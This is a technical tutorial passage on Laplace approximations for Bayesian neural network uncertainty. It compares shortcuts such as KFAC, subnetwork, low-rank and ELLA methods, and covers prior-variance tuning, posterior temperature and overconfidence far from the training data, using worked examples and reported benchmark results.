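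The second step replaces the average of a product with a product of averages. Suppose a layer has one weight, its squared inputs on two training examples are 1 and 4, and the matching output curvatures are 4 and 1. The true average curvature is 4, but KFAC gives $2.5\times2.5=6.25$, which makes the variance too small. If the output curvatures are 1 and 4 instead, the true average is 8.5, but KFAC still gives 6.25, which makes the variance too large.

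Each layer of the two-weight network has a single weight, so the first step removes the only correlation. The second step happens to be exact here, so KFAC gives the same $0.364x^2$ as the diagonal shortcut. In wider networks, KFAC has the advantage of keeping correlations within each layer.

### Treating most weights as known: last layer and subnetworks

Last-layer Laplace computes a covariance for the final layer and treats all earlier weights as known. Gillis and Trappenberg describe last-layer variants as the most practical. A final layer with 64 inputs and ten classes has 650 weights, including biases, and its full covariance matrix takes up 1.7 megabytes. The final layer of ResNet-50 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet has about two million weights. Its full matrix would take up 17 terabytes, so users need KFAC or a diagonal matrix even for that one layer.

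In the example, the last-layer shortcut treats $w$ as known and gives a variance of $2x^2/11\approx0.182x^2$, which is 4.5% too low. The gap is small because the data determine the slope well. Before any data, both weights together give a variance of $4x^2$, while $v$ alone gives $2x^2$, so the shortcut misses half of the prior variance. This suggests that it may understate uncertainty most where the training data provide the least information, which is where epistemic error bars matter most.

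In *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) prove that whichever subset of weights we choose, the average predictive variance cannot exceed that of full Laplace, and adding weights to the subset cannot widen the gap. This is because treating a weight as known is the same as conditioning on its value, and conditioning never increases the variance of a Gaussian.

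The predictive variance depends heavily on which weights are in the subset. An earlier method, which Raha and colleagues call Subnet Diagonal, chooses the weights with the lowest curvature because their posterior variance is highest. Many of these weights hardly affect the output. For example, a weight feeding a ReLU that is always off has no curvature, so it keeps its full prior variance even though changing it does nothing. Faller and Martin (2026), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, found that this selection rule gave zero predictive variance on all of their regression datasets. On one dataset, 93% of the network's weights had gradients of almost zero.

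Raha and colleagues propose two other rules:

- **Gradient-Laplace** chooses the $k$ weights with the largest average squared gradient of the output.
- **Greedy-Laplace** starts with the $2k$ weights that Gradient-Laplace would choose. It then picks $k$ of them one at a time and updates the remaining curvature after each pick, to account for correlations.

As the dataset grows, Gradient-Laplace provably becomes the best possible way to choose $k$ weights and Subnet Diagonal the worst, assuming equal prior variances and a curvature matrix in which the correlations do not distinguish one weight from another. Real networks need not satisfy the second assumption, so the experiments matter too. On image classifiers with 270,000 to 860,000 weights, the new rules reduced the average error in the predictive standard deviation roughly tenfold compared with Subnet Diagonal. Greedy-Laplace had no advantage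 over Gradient-Laplace on the smallest of these networks, but a clear one on a network with 1.73 million weights.

Better subsets also improved decisions in a simulated task called the Wheel Bandit. An algorithm repeatedly chooses among five options, and a large reward is available only for a small share of inputs, so exploring at the right times depends on good error bars. The score is regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. With 500 of the network's 11,001 weights, Gradient-Laplace had a regret of 8,212, compared with 33,796 for Subnet Diagonal and 30,266 for last-layer Laplace. With 100 weights, Gradient-Laplace's regret rose to 38,177. Greedy-Laplace did best at that size, with 21,569, compared with 47,185 for Subnet Diagonal.

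For very large pretrained models, a related option is to place uncertainty only on small matrices added during fine-tuning. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) uses one $r\times r$ matrix per layer. A diagonal Laplace approximation stores $r^2$ numbers per layer, and the version of KFAC used there stores about $r^4$. For 100 layers and $r=16$, the diagonal approximation takes about 100 kilobytes and KFAC about 26 megabytes. The error bars leave out uncertainty about the pretrained weights.

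### Keeping a few directions: low rank and ELLA

Low-rank methods keep a small number of weight combinations, or directions, instead of individual weights. In the two-weight network, one direction is enough because the output depends only on the direction that raises both weights together. Keeping that direction gives exactly $0.190x^2$.

Larger networks have many relevant directions, and choosing them by curvature alone is risky. Suppose an output depends equally on two directions with total precisions of 100 and 2, including 1 from the prior in each. The full variance is $0.01+0.5=0.51$. If we keep only the direction with the higher curvature, the variance drops by 98% to 0.01. If we instead give the discarded direction its prior variance of 1, the total is 1.01, almost twice the correct value. Low-rank error bars can therefore be too narrow or too wide, depending on how the method treats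 the directions it discards.

*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* keeps the directions of highest curvature and adds more until the intervals cover enough held-out data. Its experiments show that keeping too few directions produces intervals that cover too little of the data. On a one-dimensional regression problem, using linearised predictions and 50 directions, nominal 95% intervals covered about 75% of held-out points with 100 training points and about 40% with 1,000. On a concrete-strength dataset, with a network of about a million weights and 50 directions, 90% intervals from sampled predictions covered only about 60%.

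Part of this shortfall probably comes from noise in the held-out targets, because the intervals appear to include only weight uncertainty. Even exact intervals of this kind shrink as the training set grows, so they cover fewer noisy targets. The paper replaces the summed training loss in the posterior with the average, after which two to four directions gave the desired coverage. However, this divides the data's weight by $N$, which changes the posterior itself and so doesn't approximate standard Laplace more closely.

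Faller and Martin choose directions by their contribution to the predictive covariance instead. They derive the best subspace of a given size for a given set of inputs. On small networks, this subspace came close to full Laplace with less than 1% as many directions as weights. Computing it requires the full covariance, so their practical version approximates that covariance with KFAC or a diagonal matrix to choose the directions, then uses the true GGN within the subspace. Each direction has one number per weight, so storing 100 directions for a network with 11 million weights takes about 4.5 gigabytes.

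ELLA, short for accelerated linearised Laplace, approximates the kernel of the Gaussian process form. Deng, Zhou and Zhu (2022), in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, use the Nyström method, which estimates a large kernel matrix from a random sample of its rows and columns. The steps are:

1. Draw $M$ random pairs of a training image and a class, and compute the gradient of that class's logit for each.
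2. Form the $M\times M$ kernel matrix of these gradients and find its $K$ main eigenvectors.
3. Use them to construct $K$ weight directions, $v_1,\dots,v_K$.
4. Go through the training data once to compute the $K\times K$ precision matrix in those directions, and invert it.

At prediction time, ELLA computes the products $J(x)v_k$ with $K$ forward passes, without forming the whole Jacobian. By default, $M=2{,}000$ and $K=20$, and storing the 20 directions takes 80 megabytes per million weights. Deng and colleagues note that the Nyström method is algebraically equivalent to a sparse variational Gaussian process, which summarises the training set with inducing points.

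ELLA assigns zero variance outside its $K$ directions, so with the same prior and training data its error bars can't be wider than those of full linearised Laplace. The paper's error bound falls as $M$ grows, but it always includes the prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, the most that a discarded direction can contribute per unit of squared Jacobian.

ELLA scales to ImageNet, where the standard Laplace library ran out of memory or took too long. ELLA reduced the ECE of a ResNet-50 there from 0.037 to 0.018 and its NLL from 0.962 to 0.948. However, Deng and colleagues found that fitting ELLA to more training data first improved the test NLL and then worsened it, because the error bars became too narrow. They recommend stopping before the validation NLL starts to rise. This improves the NLL by moving away from the full-data Laplace posterior.

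### Drawing posterior samples by optimisation

*Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) avoids computing the covariance matrix. It builds on the older result that solving a randomly perturbed least-squares problem gives a sample from the posterior of a linear Gaussian model.

For regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, we first draw a weight vector $\theta_0$ from a Gaussian with mean zero and the prior variance. We also draw a noise value $\epsilon_n$ for each training point. Then we minimise

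$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\epsilon_n-J(x_n)\theta\right)^2+\frac{1}{2\sigma_0^2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

The minimiser is an exact random draw of the change in the weights, with covariance $\Sigma$. In the two-weight example, suppose $\theta_0$ changes the slope by 2 and the noise values are 1 and −0.5. The sampled change in the slope is

$$\frac{2/4+1\times1+2\times(-0.5)}{1/4+5}\approx0.095.$$

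Over many draws, the variance of this change is 4/21, the same as for full linearised Laplace.

Each sample requires its own optimisation run, but the optimiser needs only products of the Jacobian with vectors. A sample takes as much memory as the network's weights, so 64 samples take 256 megabytes per million weights. This makes the approach suitable for problems as large as ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

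If the optimiser converges, the method does not systematically make error bars too wide or too narrow. The estimated variance of an output has a random error of about 18% with 64 samples and about 35% with 16. Stopping gradient descent early biases the variance in directions where the optimiser has not converged, making it too small if the optimiser starts at zero and too large if it starts at $\theta_0$.

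### How close the shortcuts come to full Laplace

*Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (Fifen, Karambal and Hennig, 2026) compares several shortcuts with an exact calculation. It also tests a new method based on the Lanczos algorithm, which explores a large matrix by repeatedly multiplying it by vectors. Standard Lanczos stops after a fixed number of steps and assigns zero variance to the directions it has not explored. The new method instead assigns them their average variance, estimated from random probes, and corrects for the link between explored and unexplored directions.

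Their measure of fidelity is a KL divergence between two Gaussians over the logits of a test image. Both have mean zero. One has the exact $C\times C$ covariance $S$ of the logits, where $C$ is the number of classes, and the other has the approximate covariance $\hat S$:

$$\text{KL}=\tfrac12\left[\operatorname{tr}(\hat S^{-1}S)-C+\ln\det\hat S-\ln\det S\right].$$

The reported figure is the average over test images. It penalises variances that are too small more than ones that are too large. For a single logit, a variance ten times too small gives 3.35, while one ten times too large gives 0.70. The formula does not use the true labels.

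The table shows results for a network with 11,878 weights trained on Fashion-MNIST. The total variance column is calculated from the logarithms reported in the paper.

| Method | KL divergence | Total variance compared with exact | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact full Laplace | 0 | – | 0.2498 | 0.0154 |
| New Lanczos method, 1,000 steps | 0.016 | +7% | 0.2499 | 0.0168 |
| KFAC | 0.98 | +44% | 0.2604 | 0.0260 |
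| Diagonal | 5.25 | −19% | 0.2536 | 0.0152 |
| ELLA | 7.90 | −62% | 0.2543 | 0.0191 |
| Trained network alone | – | – | 0.2613 | 0.0275 |

The diagonal shortcut has the lowest ECE in the table, although its divergence is more than 300 times that of the Lanczos method. Their ECEs differ by less than two standard errors, and the Lanczos method scored 0.0151 with 670 steps. KFAC is much closer to exact Laplace than the diagonal shortcut, but its calibration is clearly worse.

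A shortcut can give good calibration even if it approximates the exact covariance poorly. The divergence measures how far the shortcut's covariance is from the exact one, while ECE compares confidence with the true labels. ECE also averages over many images, so error bars that are too wide on some can offset ones that are too narrow on others. Fifen and colleagues also calculated probabilities with the probit approximation, which in its usual form uses the variance of each logit but ignores correlations between logits. If the exact covariance has two logits with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and a shortcut sets the correlation to zero, the divergence is 1.96, but the probit probabilities and the ECE stay the same.

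A closer approximation can worsen calibration. When Faller and Martin increased the number of directions from 50 to 100 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, their KFAC-based method captured more of the full Laplace variance, but its ECE rose from 0.041 to 0.048. The trained network alone had an ECE of 0.040.

An important limitation of these fidelity results is that Fifen and colleagues computed the "exact" curvature from only 200 training images and scaled it up to represent 50,000. Their CIFAR-10 network has 672,890 weights, but 200 images with ten classes can constrain at most 2,000 directions. Almost all the others keep their prior variance, so it is easy to assign the correct variance to directions a method hasn't explored. On CIFAR-10, the Lanczos method reached a divergence below 0.0001, while the diagonal, KFAC and ELLA shortcuts were all between 0.36 and 0.39. Diagonal and KFAC overstated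 the total variance by 46% and 59%. ELLA overstated it by about 7%, which a pure projection of the same matrix could not do, so the implementation probably differs in some detail.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which diagonal and last-layer methods often predicted as well as more faithful ones, and suggests that the structure of the covariance matters less than expected. The similar NLL values in the table fit this, but results from Deng and colleagues do not. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56, they measured an NLL of 0.252 for the trained network, 0.213 for last-layer Laplace and 0.187 for ELLA, but 0.843 for diagonal Laplace and 1.174 for KFAC. The KFAC version had an accuracy of 90% but an ECE of 0.58, so its predictions were far too uncertain. They had tuned the prior for these methods and could not explain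 the failure.

### Choosing a shortcut

The memory figures below assume four bytes per number and leave out the network itself and temporary storage. The size ranges are rough guides.

| Network | Is variance from the whole network needed? | Option | Extra memory | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 20,000 weights | Yes | Full matrix | 1.6 GB at 20,000 weights | None from a shortcut |
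| Up to a few million weights, with about 2,000 training points and one output | Yes | Gaussian process form | 16 MB for the kernel matrix | None if these are all the training data |
| 100,000 to a few million weights | Yes, accurately | New Lanczos method, 500 steps | 2 GB per million weights | Small in the 2026 tests |
| 100,000 to a few million weights | Yes, roughly | KFAC | 8 MB for a 1,000 × 1,000 layer | Either direction; too wide in the 2026 tests |
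| 100,000 to a few million weights | Partly | Gradient-Laplace or Greedy-Laplace, 10,000 weights | 400 MB | Too narrow |
| Tens of millions of weights | Yes | 64 posterior samples by optimisation | 256 MB per million weights | Random error of about 18% in each variance |
| Tens of millions of weights | Partly | ELLA, 20 directions | 80 MB per million weights | Usually too narrow |
| Any size, few classes | No | Last layer | 1.7 MB for 64 inputs and 10 classes | Too narrow |
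| Very large pretrained model | No | Laplace on small fine-tuning matrices | 0.1–26 MB for 100 layers and $r=16$ | Leaves out uncertainty about the pretrained weights |

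## Setting the prior variance, noise and temperature

In the two-weight example, the prior variance was 1. In practice someone has to choose it, and this choice can change the error bars more than any approximation of the curvature.

Let $s$ be the prior variance of each weight. If we keep the fitted weights fixed, the epistemic variance of the output for positive $x$ is $4sx^2/(1+20s)$. The data do not constrain the difference $v-w$, so an output that depended on it would have a variance of $2s$.

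| Prior variance $s$ | Variance of the network's output | Variance of an output equal to $v-w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0.033x^2$ | 0.02 |
| 1 | $0.190x^2$ | 2 |
| 100 | $0.200x^2$ | 200 |

Raising $s$ from 1 to 100 increases the first variance by 5%, and no value of $s$ can raise it above $0.2x^2$. The second variance is proportional to $s$, so it grows 100-fold and has no upper limit. Unfamiliar inputs are more likely to depend on directions that the training data did not constrain, so the prior matters most for the inputs where a warning is needed.

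Because $s$ does not scale all variances equally, it can also change which inputs look most uncertain. *σTransfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo et al., 2026) measured how well a digit classifier's uncertainty separated digits from other handwritten characters. With a prior precision tuned on a much smaller network, the OOD AUROC was 0.418, worse than random guessing. With a precision tuned on the classifier itself, it was 0.745. Scaling each layer's prior to suit the network's width raised the AUROC to 0.950. The trained weights were the same in all three cases.

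### Weight decay and noise

The simplest choice is the prior variance that the training weight decay implies, which also makes the trained weights at least roughly the MAP estimate. However, developers usually choose weight decay for accuracy, which depends on where the weights end up, not on how uncertain they are. Training without weight decay implies an infinite prior variance, which makes the error bars infinite in every direction that the data don't constrain. Daxberger and colleagues note that tuning the prior variance again for the Laplace step typically helps.

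Regression also needs a noise variance $\sigma^2$. Assuming less noise lowers the epistemic variance too, because it makes the data look more informative. If we lower $\sigma^2$ from 1 to 0.1 in the example, the epistemic variance at $x=1$ falls from 0.19 to 0.02 and the total from 1.19 to 0.12.

Training residuals give a poor estimate of the noise because the network has been fitted to the same data. In the example, their mean square is 0.1, although the stated noise variance is 1. Held-out residuals are safer, but they include the network's errors as well as noise. Classification has no separate noise variance because the predicted probabilities already describe how noisy the labels are.

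### The marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the probability of the training data after averaging over all weights that the prior allows. It is the constant $p(\mathcal D)$ in Bayes' rule, and the Laplace approximation gives an estimate of it:

$$\log p(\mathcal D\mid s)\approx\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta^*)-\frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{2s}-\frac12\log\det(I+sH).$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the trained weights and $H$ is the GGN matrix without the prior. The terms have different effects:

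- **Fit.** The first term is higher when the trained network explains the data well. It does not depend on $s$ if the weights stay fixed.
- **Size of the weights.** The second term favours a prior wide enough to make the trained weights plausible.
- **Complexity.** The third term favours a narrow prior. For a direction with curvature $h$, it subtracts the logarithm of $\sqrt{1+sh}$, which is the prior standard deviation divided by the posterior one. A very wide prior wastes most of its probability on weights that fit badly.

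In the example, the last two terms are $-2/s-\tfrac12\log(1+20s)$. They add up to −200.1 at $s=0.01$, −3.5 at $s=1$ and −3.8 at $s=100$, with a maximum of −2.7 at $s\approx4.05$. At the maximum,

$$s=\frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\sum_i\frac{sh_i}{1+sh_i},$$

where $\gamma$ is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. Here the squared weights add up to 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.99.

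This choice gives $v-w$ a variance of 8.1, even though the data contain no information about that direction. The number comes from the size of the trained weights and the assumption that all weights share one prior variance.

This method needs no validation data and can tune many prior variances at once. Its main computational difficulty is the determinant. Antorán Cabiscol avoids computing it by tuning the prior with posterior samples, and has applied this approach to ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Samples can be used because $\gamma$ equals the average of $\delta^\top H\delta$ over random weight changes $\delta$ drawn from the Laplace Gaussian.

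Practitioners can also tune the prior during training. Daxberger and colleagues found this reliable only when they treated all weights as uncertain, not just the last layer's. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, tuning during training could improve on tuning afterwards. With augmentation and a strong pretrained network, it only matched tuning afterwards. Variational versions of linearised Laplace can tune the prior through their own objective, though this can make the prior variance collapse.

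### Why modern networks break the formula

The formula assumes that the trained weights minimise the regularised loss. MacKay's original procedure alternated between training the network and updating the prior. Retraining a modern network each time would take too much computation, so most users train once and tune the prior once. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can give badly wrong prior variances for two reasons.

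Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so the slope of the loss is not zero. The formula ignores this slope and treats the current weights as the minimum. Suppose training stops at $v=w=0.5$ in the example. The squared weights add up to only 0.5, and the formula gives $s\approx0.76$. The linear model around that point fits the data best with much larger weights, and using those gives $s\approx11.6$.

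The correction is to use the optimum of the linear model:

1. Compute the Jacobians and curvature at the trained weights, as before.
2. For the current prior, find the weights $\theta_{\text{lin}}$ that minimise the linear model's loss. This is a convex problem, so there are no bad local minima.
3. Put $\|\theta_{\text{lin}}\|^2$ into the marginal likelihood in place of $\|\theta^*\|^2$, and update the prior.
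4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither changes.

The predictions still come from the original network, and only the error bars change.

Training for longer does not remove the need for this correction. Antorán and colleagues found that the corrected and uncorrected error bars differed more as training continued, although they had expected the difference to shrink.

The other reason is normalisation layers, such as batch normalisation, which rescale a layer's activations to a standard size. Shrinking the weights before such a layer reduces the weight penalty without changing the network's output, so the regularised loss has no minimum. The final scale of the weights depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

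The arbitrary scale of normalised weights affects the error bars. Doubling these weights halves their Jacobian entries, so with a fixed prior variance they contribute a quarter as much to the output's prior variance. If they have their own prior variance, tuning quadruples it and cancels the change exactly. Tuning a prior variance shared with other weights cannot do this. Antorán and colleagues therefore recommend a separate prior variance for each normalised group, which usually means one per layer.

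The table shows their test NLL. Within each row, the predictive means are identical and only the variances differ. The first two networks are small enough to use the full curvature matrix, while ResNet-50 uses KFAC. FixUp is a way of training deep networks without normalisation layers.

| Network and task | Uncorrected, one prior variance | Uncorrected, one per layer | Corrected, one prior variance | Corrected, one per layer |
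|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet, digits | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| U-Net, image reconstruction | −1.164 | −1.703 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| ResNet-50 with FixUp, CIFAR-10 | 0.412 | 0.360 | 0.249 | 0.193 |

Using the linear model's optimum helps in every row. Separate prior variances help the U-Net a great deal but make little difference to the networks with batch normalisation.

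Omitting the constant term from the linear model reduced the NLL of the two ResNet-50s further, to 0.109 and 0.096 with one prior variance per layer. For the network with batch normalisation, this simplified model is mathematically the same as the full one, so the improvement presumably comes from easier optimisation. Users should therefore check that step 2 has converged.

### Searching on validation data

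Validation search tries many prior variances and keeps the one with the lowest NLL on held-out data. It does not assume that the network reached an optimum. Bergna and colleagues made validation search their main method after finding that the prior variance with the highest marginal likelihood for their image classifiers was not the one with the best test NLL. They had trained these networks without weight decay.

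Validation search is weak because held-out data usually resemble the training data. In the two-weight example, the total variance at a held-out point $x=1$ is 1.19 with $s=1$ and 1.20 with $s=100$, so the NLL is nearly the same, yet the variance of $v-w$ differs by a factor of 100. Some researchers add unfamiliar inputs to the search, as Daxberger and colleagues note, but the result then depends on which inputs they pick.

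The search can also take a lot of computation, because each candidate needs a new posterior. Bergna and colleagues reduce this by searching on a narrow network and reusing the result on a wide one. This is normally unreliable because the kernel changes with width, which changes the size of the error bars. Their method trains both networks with μP, a scheme that keeps training behaviour stable as width grows, and then rescales each layer's prior to keep the kernel stable too.

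A prior precision found on a small network can be reused on a larger one, though the larger network still needs one Laplace fit of its own. On handwritten digits, searching 61 precisions took 1.5 seconds at width 128 and 7,560 seconds at width 4,096. Reusing the narrow network's precision changed the wide network's test NLL by only 0.002. For public language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, reuse raised the NLL by less than 0.0001 on average across ten tasks, but the median speedup was only 2.3-fold because the search on the larger model was already fast.

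### Matching prior predictions to the data

Another approach is to choose a prior whose predictions vary about as much as the data require. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) applies this to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two small matrices, whose inner dimension is the rank $r$. The prior describes how large this update is likely to be.

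The estimate uses the pretrained model's errors on the fine-tuning data. If one update is going to correct all of these errors, then two examples that respond to the weights in similar ways should have similar errors. Let $r_n$ be the label minus the predicted probability on example $n$, and $g_n$ the gradient of that prediction. If $q$ is the prior variance of each entry of the update, then for two different examples

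$$\mathbb E[r_nr_m]\approx q\,g_n^\top g_m.$$

For instance, errors of 0.5 and 0.4 with a gradient product of 4 give an estimate of $q = 0.5 \times 0.4 / 4 = 0.05$. The method fits one $q$ to all pairs by least squares and converts it into a prior precision for the small matrices. It leaves out products of an example with itself, because label noise would inflate them. The calculation took at most 40 seconds, while fine-tuning took 30 to 40 minutes.

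The experiments used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on three sentiment tasks and one news classification task. The training sets had 64 to 4,096 examples, with 20% set aside for validation. Most settings used three random seeds. All methods used the same fine-tuned weights and KFAC curvature, and made linearised predictions. For OOD AUROC, the unfamiliar inputs were news articles for the sentiment tasks and film reviews for the news task.

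The table averages the reported results over the four tasks.

| Method | NLL, 64 examples | NLL, 1,024 | NLL, 4,096 | ECE, 1,024 | OOD AUROC, 64 | OOD AUROC, 1,024 | OOD AUROC, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network alone | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.07 | – | – | – |
| Laplace, marginal likelihood | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Laplace, prior matching | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
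| Laplace, validation search | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuned network with temperature scaling | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.02 | – | – | – |

On small datasets, prior matching gives much better results than the marginal likelihood, and it doesn't use validation labels. Validation search has a lower NLL than prior matching, but the two detect unfamiliar inputs about equally well. Prior matching had the higher AUROC in 30 of 34 runs on the sentiment tasks, while validation search was ahead by 0.01 to 0.02 on the news task. A prior chosen for its NLL on familiar data is therefore not necessarily the best one for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

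In the last row, temperature scaling of the plain network almost matches the NLL of the best Laplace method when there are 1,024 or more examples. At those sizes, any practical advantage of Laplace would have to come from unfamiliar inputs, but the main comparison gives no AUROC for the plain network. With 64 examples, the validation set has only 13, too few to choose a temperature reliably.

The marginal likelihood did worst on the news task with 64 examples. Its error bars were so wide that accuracy fell from 86% to 40%, and its AUROC was 0.36. This appears to be the problem Antorán and colleagues identified, because the fine-tuning used no weight decay and the comparison used the uncorrected formula. When Kuśmierczyk and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the weight decay that their estimated prior implies, the marginal likelihood gave a similar precision and matched their method's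 NLL and calibration. They did not test the corrected formula.

Prior matching relies on an approximation that holds only for small updates, and it works less well at high ranks. In theory the precision should fall as $1/\sqrt r$, but the best precision in the experiments fell roughly as $1/r$, because linearised predictions respond differently to the rank. With 1,024 news examples, prior matching gave an NLL of 0.37 at rank 4 and 0.49 at rank 64, although about 0.30 was achievable at both. Rescaling the predictions with a temperature chosen on validation data removed the excess NLL.

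### Posterior temperature

A posterior temperature $T$ replaces the posterior with

$$p_T(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\propto\left[p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\right]^{1/T}.$$

A posterior with $T$ below 1 is called "cold" and is narrower than the posterior given by Bayes' rule, while one with $T$ above 1 is called "warm" and is wider. Temperature scaling, by contrast, does not change the distribution over weights.

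A temperature of $T$ multiplies the covariance of a Laplace Gaussian by $T$. With $T=0.1$, every variance in the two-weight example becomes ten times smaller, including that of $v-w$, which falls from 2 to 0.2. Because the factor is the same for all variances, their ranking doesn't change. Temperature can therefore correct the overall size of the error bars, but it cannot improve the AUROC if the score is the epistemic variance of a single output.

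Cheng and colleagues distinguish cooling the whole posterior from applying the temperature only to the likelihood, as some researchers do. In the second case, setting $T=0.1$ has the same effect as counting each training example ten times. The variance of the network's output falls from $0.190x^2$ to $0.020x^2$, but the variance of $v-w$ stays at 2 because the data give no information about it. Papers use both definitions, so a reported temperature is hard to interpret without the formula.

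Tuning the prior variance keeps the method within Bayes' rule, although the data now help to choose the prior. Tuning $T$ departs further from it, because any value other than 1 gives a distribution that is not the posterior of the stated model. If such a value works better, the likelihood, the prior or the approximation must be wrong in some way. *Priors Matter* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes cooling as "deliberately underestimating uncertainty", but its agents tended to perform better at lower temperatures on a set of small video games.

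Cheng and colleagues review the possible causes. The likelihood may be wrong because curators filter and clean image datasets, which can leave the labels less noisy than the model assumes. The usual Gaussian prior may favour implausible functions. The approximate posterior may also be too wide, and an earlier study they cite found that cooling can compensate for this in mean-field variational inference. These causes need different remedies, but a tuned temperature does not show which cause is present. The effect of cooling also varies between inference methods, so a temperature tuned for one may not suit another.

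## Testing the estimate on unfamiliar inputs and confident errors

Once the prior variance and the noise are set, the formula $J(x)\Sigma J(x)^\top$ gives an error bar at every input. The error bar is wide only if the output at that input depends on weight changes that the training data didn't constrain. The formula doesn't measure how unusual the input is, so an unfamiliar input can get a narrow error bar even when the network's prediction is wrong.

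### Far from the data

A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. One class almost always has a higher rate than the others, so its lead grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in 2019.

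Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed what a Gaussian over the weights changes in the two-class case. Far out, the Jacobian also grows in proportion to the distance, so the standard deviation of the logit grows linearly, just as its mean does. If the mean at distance $r$ is $ar$ and the standard deviation is $br$, the probit formula gives

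$$z=\frac{ar}{\sqrt{1+\pi b^2r^2/8}}\;\longrightarrow\;\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}}\,\frac ab\approx1.6\,\frac ab .$$

The corrected logit levels off, so the confidence stays below 1. The ratio $a/b$ determines how far below. The standard deviation must be about 73% of the mean for the confidence to level off at 90%, and about 145% of the mean for it to level off at 75%.

Kristiadi and colleagues also proved a bound for the case where only the last layer is uncertain. If $\mu$ is the vector of last-layer weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is their smallest posterior variance in any direction, the limiting confidence is at most

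$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-B}},\qquad B=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}.$$

This guarantee can be very weak. If the weights have a norm of 5 and the smallest posterior standard deviation is 0.1, $B$ is about 80 and the bound is practically 1. For the bound to fall to 99%, the smallest standard deviation would have to be about 35% of the norm.

To check how much protection the two-weight network gets, suppose its output is a logit with the same mean as before, $2x$, and the same variance, $4x^2/21$. A network trained as a classifier would have a different covariance, but the limit depends only on the ratio. The table gives the confidence in the predicted class.

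| Input $x$ | Network alone | Laplace, probit formula | Laplace, exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.9990 | 0.99998 |
| 100 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.999998 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.999998 |

The training points are at 1 and 2, so a confidence of 99.9% at $x=100$ is pure extrapolation. With Laplace, the confidence no longer tends to 100% as $x$ grows, but it is still higher far from the data than near them. The probit formula also understates the limiting confidence, which is 0.999998 when the logistic curve is averaged exactly over the Gaussian.

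A wider prior would not help here. No prior variance can raise the variance of this output above $0.2x^2$, so the limit from the probit formula cannot fall below 0.9992. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that where a wider prior does have an effect, it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, so users cannot make it as wide as possible. More data of the same kind makes the problem worse. With 100 times as many points at the same two inputs and the same fitted weights, the corrected logit would level off at about 71 instead of 7.3.

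Kristiadi and colleagues got much better results on their own toy dataset. Laplace was confident near the data and uncertain far away, whether it treated the weights in all layers as uncertain or only those in the last, while temperature scaling left the network overconfident. In a summary for the website Machine Learning for Science, Kristiadi and Hennig write that the approach "prevents overconfidence on out of distribution data". The theorem supports only the weaker claim that confidence does not reach 1 as an input moves away in a straight line. Most unfamiliar images are not far away in this sense, because their pixel values lie in the same range as those of the training images.

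### Zero Jacobians and gaps between clusters

As we saw when fitting the estimate, the two-weight network has a zero Jacobian at $x=-1$, so linearised Laplace gives zero epistemic variance there, although no training data lie nearby. Adding an output bias helps only a little. If the bias has a prior variance of 1 and we retrain on the same two points, the epistemic variance is 0.77 at both $x=-1$ and $x=-1{,}000$, because the bias is the only parameter that affects the output for negative $x$.

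In a wide network, the units are rarely all off at once, but each unit that is off adds nothing to the variance. An unfamiliar image that activates few units can therefore get a narrower error bar than a familiar one. Users can check for this by recording the size of the Jacobian along with the variance. If both are tiny, the output is insensitive to the weights, so the narrow error bar does not mean that the data determine the answer.

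Gaps between clusters of data are a problem for a different reason. For the variance to be low at two clusters and high between them, the effects of weight changes must cancel at the clusters but not in the gap, which requires correlations between weights. Foong and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs in which only the output weights are uncertain, and these are uncorrelated. They proved that the variance is then a convex function of the input, so it can't be high between two points where it is low.

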